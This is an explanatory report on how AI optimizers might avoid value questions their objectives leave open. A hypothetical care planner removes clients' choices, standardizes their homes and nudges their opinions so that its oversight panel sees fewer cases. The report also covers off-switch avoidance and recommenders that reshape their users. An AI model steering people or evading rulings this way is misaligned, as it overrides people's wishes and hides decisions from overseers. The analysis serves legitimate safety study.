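# AI systems that avoid value questions by reshaping the world

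## Objectives that run out, and three ways to respond

An AI system works toward an objective, which may be a numerical reward, a written list of principles or a plain instruction. The people who write the objective have certain situations in mind, and the system eventually meets one they did not anticipate. The usual advice is that it should then stop and ask someone. A capable system can instead prevent such situations from arising. It might remove the choice that would have raised the question, make people's surroundings so uniform that nothing unusual happens, or persuade people to want the same thing. There is little direct evidence of this failure in its complete form. The case for worrying about it rests mostly on theory, small experiments, side effects of existing systems and human precedents.

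A *covered situation* is one where the system's existing objective gives an answer that the people it serves would accept. An *ambiguous situation* is one where reasonable readings of the objective conflict, or where people have not yet settled what they value. A *ruling* is a human decision on a value question that the existing objective does not settle.

### Why no objective covers everything

Lawyers faced this problem long before programmers did. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated it with a rule that bans vehicles from a park, in the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* of *The Concept of Law* (1961). A car is clearly a vehicle, but it is less clear whether bicycles, airplanes and roller skates count. Extra rules of interpretation cannot remove the doubt, because they too consist of general words that need interpreting.

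Hart attributed the problem to two handicaps, "our relative ignorance of fact" and "our relative indeterminacy of aim". Legislators cannot foresee every combination of circumstances, and they have not decided what they want in the cases they did not foresee. His example is a child's electric toy car. The people who banned vehicles chose quiet over motor-cars, but they never weighed quiet against children's fun, so they have not yet settled their aim on that point.

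Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, quotes Hart's two handicaps and argues that AI models are now in roughly the same position as judges, applying general language to cases its writers did not predict. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) likewise treats indeterminacy as a property of all natural-language instructions, including those developers use to align AI.

Some measurements support the comparison. Developers describe how their models should behave in documents called constitutions or model specifications. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for cases where these documents don't settle what a model should do. They drew pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had language models write requests that put the two values in conflict. In one request, a user wants a punchy paragraph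 telling a company's board that a move to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats. Twelve leading models of the time answered about 300,000 of these requests, and their answers diverged substantially on more than 70,000.

Models from different companies might disagree because their training differs, so the results for five OpenAI models that share one published specification are more informative. Where those five disagreed most, a panel of three AI judges faulted all five answers in 9.7% of cases, against 0.7% where they disagreed least. Any two of the judges, reading the same specification, agreed only about 70% of the time. Zhang and colleagues designed the requests to force a conflict, so the figures do not measure how often ordinary users encounter one. They do suggest that a long and careful document still leaves plenty of room for competent readers to disagree.

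### How a clear concept comes apart

Even a carefully drafted objective can develop gaps, because a concept that worked for years can stop working when the world changes.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's parable *Disguised Queries* is set in a factory where a new worker sorts blue eggs ("bleggs") from red cubes ("rubes"). Bleggs are also furry, flexible and opaque, while rubes are smooth, hard and slightly translucent. When a purple egg arrives, the worker calls over Susan, the senior sorter, who says it is obviously a blegg with a color defect.

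The factory wants the metal inside the objects. About 98% of bleggs contain vanadium, but the other 2% contain palladium, as rubes normally do. An ordinary-looking blegg that contains palladium belongs in the rube bin if the goal is to recover metal. But someone predicting whether it glows in the dark, as bleggs do, should still treat it as a blegg. Nobody had to specify which features mattered as long as they all occurred together.

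Stuart Armstrong, formerly an AI safety researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, used the same factory to explain *model splintering*, his term for a concept or goal becoming unclear when the world, or the model of it, changes. In his version, the sorter meets a furry red egg that contains vanadium and does not glow.

Suppose a system earns a point for every rube. "Count the red things" (*R*₁) and "count the cubes" (*R*₂) are both fair readings of that goal. In the original factory every red thing is a cube and every cube is red, so *R*₁(*s*) = *R*₂(*s*) in every situation *s*, and no amount of data from that factory can show which rule the owners meant. Once red eggs appear, the goal splinters in situations where *R*₁(*s*) ≠ *R*₂(*s*). Armstrong counts only readings with simple definitions, because otherwise someone could always invent a rule such as "count every red thing except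 this one", and every new object would seem to splinter the goal.

The repair is often trivial. Armstrong told the interviewer Daniel Filan, in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, that a car in a new color is still a car, and that some old concepts have a single real successor. Other concepts have several, as when the everyday idea of temperature split into the physicist's quantity and the feeling of being hot or cold.

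Death is a moral concept whose old definition has several successors. In *Concept Extrapolation*, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) imagine a police AI that learned the old definition, a stopped heart, and so arrests heart transplant surgeons. For most of the past, as Clinton (2025) recounts in *Defining Death Anew*, when the heart or the brain failed, the other soon followed, so nobody needed to say which failure was death. In the mid-twentieth century, mechanical ventilators broke that link, and hospitals began caring for patients whose hearts still beat although their brains had irreversibly stopped working.

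In 1968 a Harvard committee proposed to treat this condition as death, largely for practical reasons such as the burden on families and hospitals. A dispute followed over how much of the brain must fail. The neonatologist Paul Byrne and his co-authors insisted on physical destruction of the entire brain. The philosopher Robert Veatch thought the permanent loss of consciousness was enough, even in someone who still breathed unaided. Most of the field settled on an intermediate standard, the loss of all brain function.

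The American model statute of 1981 gave legal force to two standards for determining death, one for circulation and one for the brain. Its drafters avoided saying how the two relate because a philosophical position might have lost them support. Thirty-seven states have enacted it. An attempt to revise it began in 2020 and was paused indefinitely in 2023, after the working group failed to agree. The boundary is still changing. In *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'*, Stein (2026) reported in November on new guidelines for a way of retrieving organs that keeps blood flowing through them, and on the bioethicists who find the method troubling.

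### Wishes nobody stated and questions nobody settled

Susan knew what to do with the purple egg but had never mentioned purple, and one question was enough to get her answer. With many gaps in an AI system's objective, people likewise know what they want but have not said it.

The ventilator cases were different because in 1940 nobody had a considered view about beating hearts in bodies without brain function, so no survey could have found one. The answer to a question about such a case doesn't exist until people have deliberated about it. Hart made the same point about the toy car, arguing that when people confront the competing interests and choose between them, they make their original aim more definite. Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink (2025), in *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, add that ventilators created new options but did not by themselves determine what doctors were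 permitted to do. People had to frame the new condition as "brain death" before new duties and permissions could apply to it.

That does not make a ruling arbitrary. Ronald Dworkin, Hart's best-known critic, objected that Hart's account gives judges the freedom of a sergeant told to pick any five men for a patrol. Shiner (2011), in *Hart on Judicial Discretion*, thinks this objection fails, partly because a court that fills a gap must still respect what earlier courts decided. A panel that rules on a new kind of case for an AI system would be in much the same position, because it would have to take into account the objective and its own past rulings.

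A question can also be open because people have conflicting answers to it. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives an example from an exercise that collected principles for an AI model from the public. One proposal was that AI should be accepting of all races, religions and sexual orientations. Another was that developers should not train it on the principles of DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion). Longer interviews with the contributors might clarify what they meant, but would not settle which proposal to follow.

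### Guess, ask or change the world

A system in an ambiguous situation can guess by picking one reading of its objective and carrying on. This is quick, and people may not notice that the system made a choice. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* found that different models fall back on different readings of a principle when they have no guidance on how to read it. People can also make the guess in advance by permanently fixing the meaning of every term. Hart considered this a vice because it settles "in the dark" issues that people can judge sensibly only when they see the case.

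The system can instead ask people for a ruling. That takes time and human attention, and people sometimes fail to produce one, as happened with the stalled revision of the death statute. A system that asked about everything would be useless. Hart observed that every legal system compromises between rules that people can apply on their own and questions left for an official to settle later, and an AI system that can ask for rulings needs a similar compromise.

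The system can also change the world. Hart imagined a world with a finite number of features, where people knew every combination of them in advance. Rules could then provide for everything, and nobody would face a fresh choice. He called it "a world fit for 'mechanical' jurisprudence" and remarked that it is plainly not ours. A powerful optimizer could bring our world closer to it by reducing the number of different things that can happen, without anyone learning anything new.

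*Steering* means changing circumstances or people so that ambiguous situations arise less often, instead of getting a ruling on them. A system can do this without planning to or being aware of it. Avoiding ambiguous situations can be reasonable, and Armstrong himself recommends it as a cautious default in *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations*. Steering is a problem because no one has ruled on the situations the system avoids.

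### A care planner with 10,000 clients

An AI system might plan home care for 10,000 elderly people a year, with the objective of keeping them safe and well, respecting their wishes and staying within budget. For most clients, that objective would be enough to decide on their care. But about 600 a year might want something it does not settle, and the system would have to take each of these cases to a panel of nurses, relatives and older people. For example, a man with a failing memory might want to keep cooking with gas. A woman who often falls might refuse night visits because she would rather risk lying on the floor than have strangers in the house. A widow with dementia might want her carers to talk about her husband as if he were alive.

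The system could reduce the panel's workload by *narrowing options*. Suppose it offers three packages, none of which allows for gas cooking, nights alone or a dead husband. Clients choose whichever package comes closest. They still have their unusual wishes, but can no longer express them in a way that would require the system to consult anyone.

*Standardizing* changes the surroundings. The system has contractors replace every gas stove with an electric one on a timer, puts all clients on the same daily timetable and gives carers a fixed script for each visit. The question of whether a forgetful man may cook with gas no longer arises, because there is no gas in the house.

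*Homogenizing opinion* means influencing the clients themselves. In its daily conversations, the system mentions what most people choose, is friendlier to clients who go along with it, and brings the subject up again with those who don't. After a year, the woman who refused night visits says she likes them. This may be the hardest form to notice, because no client is left frustrated and likely to complain.

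Suppose the panel's caseload has fallen from 600 a year to 40, but nobody has decided how much risk a person may run in her own kitchen or bedroom, or whether carers may play along with a comforting falsehood. Any single change might still be justified. Electric stoves prevent fires, and some people change their minds about night visits after trying them. Counting the panel's cases isn't enough to distinguish such changes from steering, and researchers have proposed formal tests of influence to do this.

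Steering also differs from two more familiar kinds of misconduct, ignoring a ruling and slanting a question. If the panel rules that the man may keep his stove and the system removes it anyway, anyone can discover this by comparing the ruling with the kitchen. If the system asks the panel whether to "tolerate a known fire hazard in the home of a confused man", the panel still decides, and critics can object to the slanted wording because it stays on file. Steering leaves no ruling or wording to check, so an auditor could read every case that reached the panel and find nothing wrong.

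Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart formulated for monetary policy, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people try to use it to control something. Franklin and colleagues connect it with splintering because in both cases a relationship that used to hold stops holding. In the care example, a short list of panel cases indicates that the objective covers clients' lives well, until the system can shorten the list by changing those lives.

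## Why an optimizer might change the situation instead of asking

A system can have reasons to change a situation instead of asking about it, even if it has no wish to escape supervision. Asking for rulings takes time and money, so a system that needs fewer of them does its job faster and more cheaply. A cautious system that is designed to treat unfamiliar situations as dangerous also has a reason to prevent them.

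### When steering costs less than asking

Suppose a system handles *N* cases a year, a share *q*₀ of them needs a ruling, and each ruling costs *c*. Its yearly bill for rulings is *N* × *q*₀ × *c*. By steering, at a one-time price *K*, it can lower the share to *q*₁. The first year then costs *N* × *q*₁ × *c* + *K*, which is less than the old bill when

*N* × (*q*₀ − *q*₁) × *c* > *K*

Steering is therefore worthwhile for the optimizer when it takes fewer resources than the rulings it avoids. The number of rulings avoided is the number of cases times the fall in the share of cases that need a ruling.

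In a version of the home-care example with rounder figures, the planner writes 10,000 plans a year, and steering would lower the share that goes to the panel from 5% to 1%, or from 500 cases to 100. If a ruling costs 2 and steering costs 500, the system saves 800 on rulings, for a net saving of 300. With only 1,000 plans, it would avoid 40 rulings and save 80, which is less than the 500 that steering costs. The break-even point is 6,250 plans.

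The savings from steering grow with the number of cases, while the effort it takes may not. Redesigning a list of care packages takes about as much effort for 1,000 clients as for 10,000. Replacing stoves fits the formula less well, since every extra home needs another stove. Savings also add up over time. The planner with 1,000 clients saves 80 every year, so if it looks seven years ahead, it saves 560, which is enough to make steering worthwhile. A more capable system can probably also rearrange things with less effort, whereas a ruling still takes people's time unless designers find ways to reduce it.

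So far the calculation includes only the system's own gains and losses. Suppose each avoided case also leaves people worse off by 1.5, because a client gets a standard kitchen or timetable instead of the arrangement a panel would have approved. Over 10,000 plans, these losses total 600, which turns the gain of 300 into a net loss of 300.

| Plans a year | Rulings avoided | Saved on rulings | Price of steering | Gain the system counts | Loss to clients | Full balance |
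|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40 | 80 | 500 | −420 | 60 | −480 |
| 10,000 | 400 | 800 | 500 | 300 | 600 | −300 |
| 50,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 500 | 3,500 | 3,000 | 500 |

An agent whose objective omits the loss to clients will steer at 10,000 plans anyway. The panel's fees are in the budget, but the agent's designers would struggle to include the loss to clients. The objective gives no agreed answer on the avoided cases, so nobody has an agreed figure to enter for them.

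With 50,000 plans, steering is worthwhile even after counting the clients' loss. Each avoided case saves 2 and loses the clients 1.5, and at that scale the gains of 0.5 add up to more than the effort of steering. If the loss per case were 2.5, steering would do harm at any scale, even if it took no effort. Whether steering is worthwhile therefore depends on the loss per case, which the system can learn only by asking people about some of these cases.

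The formula also treats each ruling as applying to only one case. If the 500 cases raised just 25 different questions, and the panel's answers carried over from one client to the next, the system could settle everything for 50, and steering at a price of 500 would be a waste. The incentive to steer is strongest when each case is so particular that a ruling on it helps little with the next.

### Why an uncertain agent should want rulings

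The main objection to this argument is that an agent unsure of what people value should welcome rulings, because they help it choose better.

In the case of the man with a failing memory who wants to keep his gas stove, suppose keeping it is worth 10 if the panel would approve after considering his case and −10 if it would not, and replacing it is worth 0 either way. The planner thinks approval is 60% likely. If it keeps the stove without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it asks, it can keep the stove when the panel approves and replace it otherwise, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, which is 4 more than keeping the stove without asking.

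The British statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers expected utility. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and to an unpublished note by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey. In the proof, *f*(*j*, *k*) stands for what act *j* contributes to expected utility through the cases where the answer turns out to be *k*. For the stove, *f*(keep, yes) = 6, *f*(keep, no) = −4, and both figures for replacing it are 0. The theorem then follows from a general fact about sums and maximums:

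max*ⱼ* Σ*ₖ* *f*(*j*, *k*) ≤ Σ*ₖ* max*ⱼ* *f*(*j*, *k*)

The agent commits to one act regardless of the answer on the left side, which gives 2 here, and picks the best act for each answer on the right side, which gives 6. The two sides are equal only if the same act is best for every answer, in which case the information is worth nothing.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, applied this reasoning to whether an AI would let people turn it off. In their model, a robot is considering an action that has some value *U* for a human. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's aim is to maximize the human's utility, but it doesn't know *U*. A rational human allows the action only when *U* is at least 0, so the robot's incentive to wait, compared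 with its best alternative, is

Δ = min{ E[*U* | *U* > 0] × Pr(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] × Pr(*U* < 0) }

This gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks *U* could be either above or below zero. For the stove, it is the smaller of 6 and 4, which is 4, as before. Even a robot that is almost certain its plan is good loses nothing by waiting, since the human will interfere only if the plan is bad.

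If this reasoning held in every ambiguous situation, a system uncertain about human values would bring its hard cases to the panel without anyone forcing it to.

### What the two results assume

Good's theorem assumes that an agent loses negligible value by getting the information. In the stove example, a ruling gains 4, so it is still worth having if asking for it loses 2. But if the planner were 95% sure of approval, keeping the stove without asking would be worth 9 and asking would be worth 9.5 before subtracting the 2, so the planner would not ask. This loss alone leads an agent to guess when it is fairly confident, so steering needs a further explanation.

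The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, identifies other assumptions behind the proof, including that finding out does not change the thing the agent wants to know about. His example is a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry, and says he knows it is dry because he lit it earlier to check. Similarly, the widow wants her carers to talk about her husband as if he were alive, but asking her directly whether they should pretend may remind her that he is dead.

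Skyrms also points out that the same acts must be available before and after the inquiry. This condition is the important one for steering, because Good's theorem compares asking with not asking inside a fixed decision problem, and an agent that steers replaces the problem. Once the planner has removed the gas supply, only one act is left, and it is best whatever the panel thinks. The value of a ruling drops from 4 to 0, so the planner would have no reason to ask even if rulings were free. This is consistent with Good's theorem, since the two sides of its inequality are now equal.

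An agent that counted the man's interests would ask rather than remove the stove, unless it could save enough on other cases to make up for his loss. Removing the stove gives him 0, while asking gives 6, or 4 after paying for the ruling. The robot in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' off-switch game does count the human's interests, because its payoff is the human's utility. This assumption fails when steering benefits the agent but harms people. For a planner whose objective covers only safety and budget, removing the stove saves 2.

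Uncertainty alone doesn't fix this. The planner might assign probabilities to dozens of ways people could weigh safety against cost. If none of them gives any weight to a man's wish to cook as he always has, the planner will calculate no loss from overriding that wish.

The game also assumes that *U* exists before anyone makes a decision and that the human acts on it. When people have not settled a question, as with the early ventilator cases, the panel has no hidden number to reveal. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not extend to agents with imprecise beliefs or desires, given the plausible existing decision theories for imprecision. Unsettled values are a natural candidate for imprecise desires, so the theorem's guarantee is weakest in the cases where a ruling matters most. An agent in such a case may still want to ask, but the theorem no longer guarantees that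 it will.

Human error also weakens the incentive. If the panel gets one decision in five wrong, in either direction, asking about the stove is worth 4 and not 6. The gain over acting at once falls to 2, the exact cost of a ruling, and the planner becomes indifferent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger a large red off switch. When the robot's belief about *U* is a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², they show that the incentive to wait is

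Δ = *σ*² × E[*π*′] − |*μ*| × Pr(*C*)

E[*π*′] measures how strongly the human's willingness to allow the plan rises with its value, and Pr(*C*) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The incentive is stronger when the robot is more uncertain and weaker when people are more erratic. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to any robot beliefs and any pattern of human irrationality, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

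Designers can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because a very uncertain robot is not much use. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, uncertainty reduced the robot's usefulness faster when it had more actions to choose from, as a system that plans thousands of lives certainly would.

The argument can also fail when people are rational. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* gives the AI information that the human lacks, and finds that even an AI assisting a perfectly rational human sometimes avoids being switched off. A care planner that talks to 10,000 clients a day would know much that its panel does not. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an AI agent might not value learning, or might value it but not be certain of learning people's actual preferences.

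These papers all study a single decision about whether to defer. They support the view that a well-designed uncertain agent will ask when it faces a hard case, but they do not address what the agent does beforehand to influence which cases it faces.

### Caution and the unfamiliar terrain

A safety measure can also lead to steering. In several proposals, an AI assumes the worst about situations where its objective may not apply. The example in one well-known proposal is a robot that unexpectedly comes across lava.

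*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps that contain only dirt and grass. She never thinks about lava, so her reward assigns it no sensible value, and a robot that takes her reward literally may drive straight into it.

Inverse reward design treats the reward Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants, and interprets it in light of the maps she had in mind. The robot considers many candidate rewards. It judges a candidate more probable if the behavior that Alice's written reward produces on the training maps also scores well under that candidate. The robot learns a good deal about dirt and grass this way, but it stays uncertain about lava, which Alice forgot, because candidates that reward lava and candidates that penalize it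 lead to the same behavior on maps without any.

The robot then has to plan with that uncertainty. Suppose each step subtracts 1 from the score, the direct route takes 6 steps, 2 of them over lava, and a detour around the lava takes 10. The robot considers three equally likely values for a square of lava: 9, 0 and −9. The direct route scores 12, −6 or −24, and the detour always scores −10. The direct route averages −6, so a robot that maximizes the average still drives over the lava. A robot that compares the worst cases, −24 and −10, takes the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use worst-case planning because averaging discards the uncertainty that the inference produced.

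In tests on small grid maps where 5% of the squares were lava, the cautious robot entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally. The same was true in a harder version where the robot had 50 numerical features and no indicator for lava, though the cautious robot did worse when the designer had first run the terrain through a classifier. In these toy experiments, the robot could avoid the lava but could not change it.

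Worst-case planning compares each outcome with a baseline, and the choice of baseline affects what the robot does when it is unsure. If the baseline is its starting position, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. If the baseline is the average of what it met in training, the robot tries to match its training conditions. The training baseline worked best in the team's comparison, which they attribute to the similarity between the training and test maps. On a grid, the robot matches those conditions by choosing a route with plenty of dirt. A system that could alter terrain could also match them by changing the terrain.

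*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes this kind of policy as seeking states where the possible rewards have low variance, meaning that they roughly agree. These states are close to what this report calls covered situations. A policy that favors them has an incentive to create more of them if it can.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot avoids unfamiliar good things as well as unfamiliar bad ones. For example, it would walk past a giant pot of gold. They expected follow-up questions to the designer to be key to solving this. But worst-case planning doesn't itself give the robot a reason to ask them, so someone has to add one.

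### A pessimist with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a more general design that does include someone to ask. Its idealized agent holds many world-models, which are hypotheses about how the world responds to its actions and what rewards follow. The agent selects models in order of probability, starting with the most likely, until their combined probability exceeds a set threshold *β*, such as 95%. It rates each plan by the lowest value that any of the selected models gives it, and chooses the plan with the highest rating.

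At any step, the agent can let a mentor choose the action instead. It first draws one world-model and one model of the mentor's behavior at random, weighted by the probability it assigns to each, and calculates how well the mentor would do under them. It defers if this value exceeds the worst-case value of its own best plan by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. The proof does not involve steering. The agent's surviving models come to predict the truth, so the mentor has nothing left to add. A falling query rate can therefore result from successful learning, and is not enough to show that a system has avoided questions by changing the world.

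Their main safety result is that if *β* is high enough, the agent will probably never be the one to cause an event that has never happened before, even if nobody told it that the event was bad. For any such event *E*, the proof pairs the true model of the world with a copy that is identical until *E* happens and then gives zero reward forever. Until *E* happens, no evidence can distinguish the copy from the original, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent has to keep both. Under the copy, any plan that causes *E* immediately is worth nothing, so the agent will do something else, or call the mentor if every plan looks equally bad.

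The guarantee applies to an ideal agent. Cohen and Hutter do not offer a practical algorithm for a powerful version, but they hope that approximations would keep some of the ideal agent's caution.

### From avoiding to preventing

The lava robot's situation is mainly its location, so it can avoid lava by going somewhere else, and people can still walk across the lava if they want to. The care planner's situation consists of the lives of 10,000 people. If one of them makes an unusual choice, the planner is in an unusual situation even if it did nothing. Because it can't go somewhere else, it can avoid unusual situations only by stopping people from making unusual choices.

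The same step is possible in Cohen and Hutter's construction. They define an event by the agent's latest action and its whole history, including its observations, so something other people do can count as *E* once the agent observes it. In the copied model, the reward drops to zero forever after *E*, whoever caused it. An agent that plans for this model has a reason to make *E* less likely from any source.

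Suppose the agent normally receives a reward of 1, and there is a 20% chance that clients will soon do something unprecedented on their own. Doing nothing is worth 1 under the true model but about 0.8 under the copied model, where there is a 20% chance that the reward disappears almost at once. If the agent can prevent the novelty by giving up 0.05 of reward, prevention is worth 0.95 under both models. The agent compares the worst cases, 0.95 for prevention and about 0.8 for doing nothing, and prevents the novelty. In reality, it has given up 0.05 and restricted its clients for nothing.

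Pessimism limits how the agent can do this. Cohen and Hutter show that causing an unprecedented event is, with high probability, of no use to a sufficiently pessimistic agent, and a bizarre scheme for controlling people would be unprecedented. But much steering uses ordinary methods with plenty of precedent, such as short lists of packages, electric stoves and fixed timetables. A pessimistic agent could use these freely, and by preventing novelties early, it would less often find that every plan looks worthless and have to call the mentor.

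No experiment in these papers shows an agent doing this. The step from avoiding to preventing is an inference from how the designs rate outcomes, and it applies only if the agent can influence what other people do. It suggests that a cautious agent needs limits on both the risks it takes itself and what it may do to others for the sake of caution.

### Armstrong's case for staying away

Sometimes preventing an ambiguous situation is the right thing to do. The best argument for this is Stuart Armstrong's *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations*. His main example is a race of beings created to enjoy slavery. People normally object to slavery because slaves are captives, they suffer, and they want to be free. With willing slaves, these reasons no longer occur together. Freeing them would deny them what they want, and changing their desires by force also seems wrong.

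Armstrong would not create willing slaves or conscious animals that want to be eaten. He would rather have robots without consciousness and meat grown in a vat. He proposes a general rule that when a situation breaks the usual associations around a strong preference, an AI should penalize that situation by default. The AI would initially treat it as bad and avoid it. He accepts that this rule favors the status quo, but thinks prudence about values justifies the bias.

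A commenter on the post offered a further reason. A powerful optimizer picks whichever future it rates highest, so its overestimates matter more than its underestimates. People have to live in a bad future that it overrates and picks, but they only miss an opportunity if it underrates a good one. For example, if it compares a hundred strange futures that are all actually worth 0, and misjudges each by a random amount of up to 10 in either direction, it will choose one that it overrates by nearly 10.

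Another commenter worried about favoring the status quo and asked whether people who already lived in such a world should change it back. Armstrong replied that one can decline to change beings who exist and still prefer that they had never existed. This distinction is useful for judging steering. If nobody creates a willing slave race, no existing person loses an arrangement they wanted, so the loss per avoided case may be close to zero. But the man with the gas stove already exists and has his wish, so the planner has to take something away from him to avoid his case.

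Armstrong's penalty is also provisional, since he says other considerations can outweigh it. His example is sexuality, where the old web of associations has broken down and people might, on reflection, be content with the result. But if a system prevents every instance of a new way of living, people may never gain the experience that would lead them to lift the penalty, and a default meant only as a starting point becomes permanent. So the rule is easier to defend when people have adopted it openly and can grant exceptions than when a system applies it on its own.

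### Asking before entering uncharted territory

In a later online exchange with two other AI safety researchers, Steven Byrnes and Rohin Shah, Armstrong discussed how an AI could respect such limits. He argued that a powerful AI can't have a safely small impact on the world unless it knows a lot about human values. Measured by displaced mass, for instance, slightly shifting the planets' orbits over a billion years would be a far larger impact than killing everyone on Earth. Only human values explain why people care enormously about staying alive but not about the orbits.

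Byrnes thought an AI could manage with much less than a full account of human values. It would need to know only enough to avoid anything people would find even borderline unacceptable. When in doubt, it could do nothing and leave the decision to its supervisor.

Armstrong responded by asking what the AI should do in a harder case. Suppose it knows that its actions will lead to the deployment of one of two new AI designs, and that either one will lead the world into unprecedented situations.

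Byrnes replied that the AI should take an action only if it barely resembled things like causing destruction or displeasing its supervisor. If no action met this test, the AI would do nothing. To avoid paralysis, it would also be motivated to gather evidence that a doubtful plan was acceptable, mainly by asking people. Byrnes saw that the AI might then slant its questions to get the answers it wanted. He suggested that the AI send its supervisors raw data, whose contents it did not control, so they could inspect it and adjust the AI's motivations themselves.

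Byrnes was willing to treat pushing the world into uncharted territory as unacceptable by default. If the AI also wanted to solve global warming, and its only good plan would take the world there, it would have a reason to consult its supervisors, who might permit the plan. Shah answered that the AI should behave like a well-motivated personal assistant, which would explain the two possibilities and their consequences and ask which one the person preferred. If the person's answer depended on the order of the questions, the assistant should ask how they would like to be consulted. If that failed too, it could choose at random or take an average. Under time pressure, it should make its best guess. Shah expected most such problems to be unlikely, solvable by deferring to people, or not very important.

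Both answers work well once the AI has a question to ask. In his example, however, Byrnes assumed that the AI could not easily find another plan without the problematic features. When it can, it doesn't need to consult anyone, and steering is a way of finding such plans. Giving every client an electric stove and the same timetable makes the world more familiar, so a rule that requires the AI to ask before doing something strange would not apply. Another participant raised the related concern that an optimizer searching for plans that pass a handwritten test tends to find ones that violate criteria nobody wrote down.

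Shah's assistant would avoid this if it were as well-motivated as he supposes, because a good assistant doesn't quietly remove a choice its employer would have wanted to make. The protection would then come from the assistant's motives, which also lead it to ask. The assistant has to recognize that people may want a say in whether a choice is removed.

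## How training can reward systems for making their own inputs easier

A system can end up changing the situations it faces even if rulings have no downside for it and nobody designed it to be cautious. Suppose developers score a news recommender on how accurately it predicts what users will click. It can raise its score by predicting better or by making its audience easier to predict. Training can strengthen either behavior because both raise the score, even if the system has no plan to avoid anyone's judgment.

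Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) named the second route *auto-induced distributional shift* in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. The term means a change in a system's inputs caused by its own behavior. This can change who the users are, as when an outlet that publishes inflammatory stories attracts people with extreme views and drives moderates away. It can also change how the same users respond, since people who have seen a fake story tend to find it more credible afterwards. Statisticians call the first *covariate shift* and the second *concept shift*.

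Such shifts can be welcome. People install collision alarms, for example, to make collisions rarer. But the recommender's designers wanted it to predict their existing users better, without changing them.

### Two ways to lower the error

*Performative prediction* is prediction that changes the outcomes it predicts. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this effect made reliable economic forecasting impossible (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction*). Some predictions make themselves false, as when an app reports a clear road and drivers fill it. Others come true because someone made them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a hospital model that forecasts a patient's death. The doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because of the forecast, and the patient dies.

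Machine learning theory usually leaves this out. Developers test a model with parameters *θ* on data from a fixed distribution *D*, and Risk(*θ*, *D*) is its average error on that data. In performative prediction the distribution depends on the model, so *D*(*θ*) stands for the data that people generate once *θ* is in use. The error that matters in practice is the *performative risk*, PR(*θ*) = Risk(*θ*, *D*(*θ*)). If *φ* is the model now in use and *θ* is its replacement, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split this risk into two parts:

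PR(*θ*) = Risk(*θ*, *D*(*φ*)) + [Risk(*θ*, *D*(*θ*)) − Risk(*θ*, *D*(*φ*))]

The first part is the error the new model would make on today's data, and lowering it is learning. The part in brackets is the change in error caused by the data shifting. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering. Their term is broader than steering away from ambiguous situations, because it includes any movement of the data toward a distribution with lower error. They also describe a platform's *performative power*, a measure of how far it can push people in this way.

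For example, suppose half of a site's users click on a recommended article with probability 0.5 and the other half with probability 0.9. The current model cannot tell the two groups apart, so it predicts 0.7 for everyone, and its squared error averages 0.21. A new model learns to distinguish them. The best prediction for a user who clicks with probability *p* is *p*, which leaves an average squared error of *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.25 for the first group and 0.09 for the second, or 0.17 overall. If the remaining variation is chance, further learning cannot reduce the error below 0.17.

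Suppose the new model's recommendations also bore the first group, and they leave. Everyone who remains clicks with probability 0.9, so the error is 0.09. In the formula, 0.09 = 0.17 + (0.09 − 0.17). Learning lowered the error by 0.04, and the loss of half the audience lowered it by another 0.08. A developer who watched only the total error would see it fall from 0.21 to 0.09 and might credit the whole drop to better prediction.

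The score also does not measure how people are affected. If the first group had stayed and come to click 90% of the time, the error would again be 0.09. If they had stayed but lost all interest and never clicked, it would be 0.045, the lowest of all.

### Whether training finds the second way

Developers typically deploy a model, collect new data and retrain on it. Each round of retraining minimizes error on the data the previous model produced and treats that data as fixed, so ordinary training does not optimize the steering term. Under certain conditions, the process settles on a *performatively stable* model, which has the lowest error of any model on the data that its own deployment generates. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such a model to an echo chamber, because nothing in its data indicates that another model would do better.

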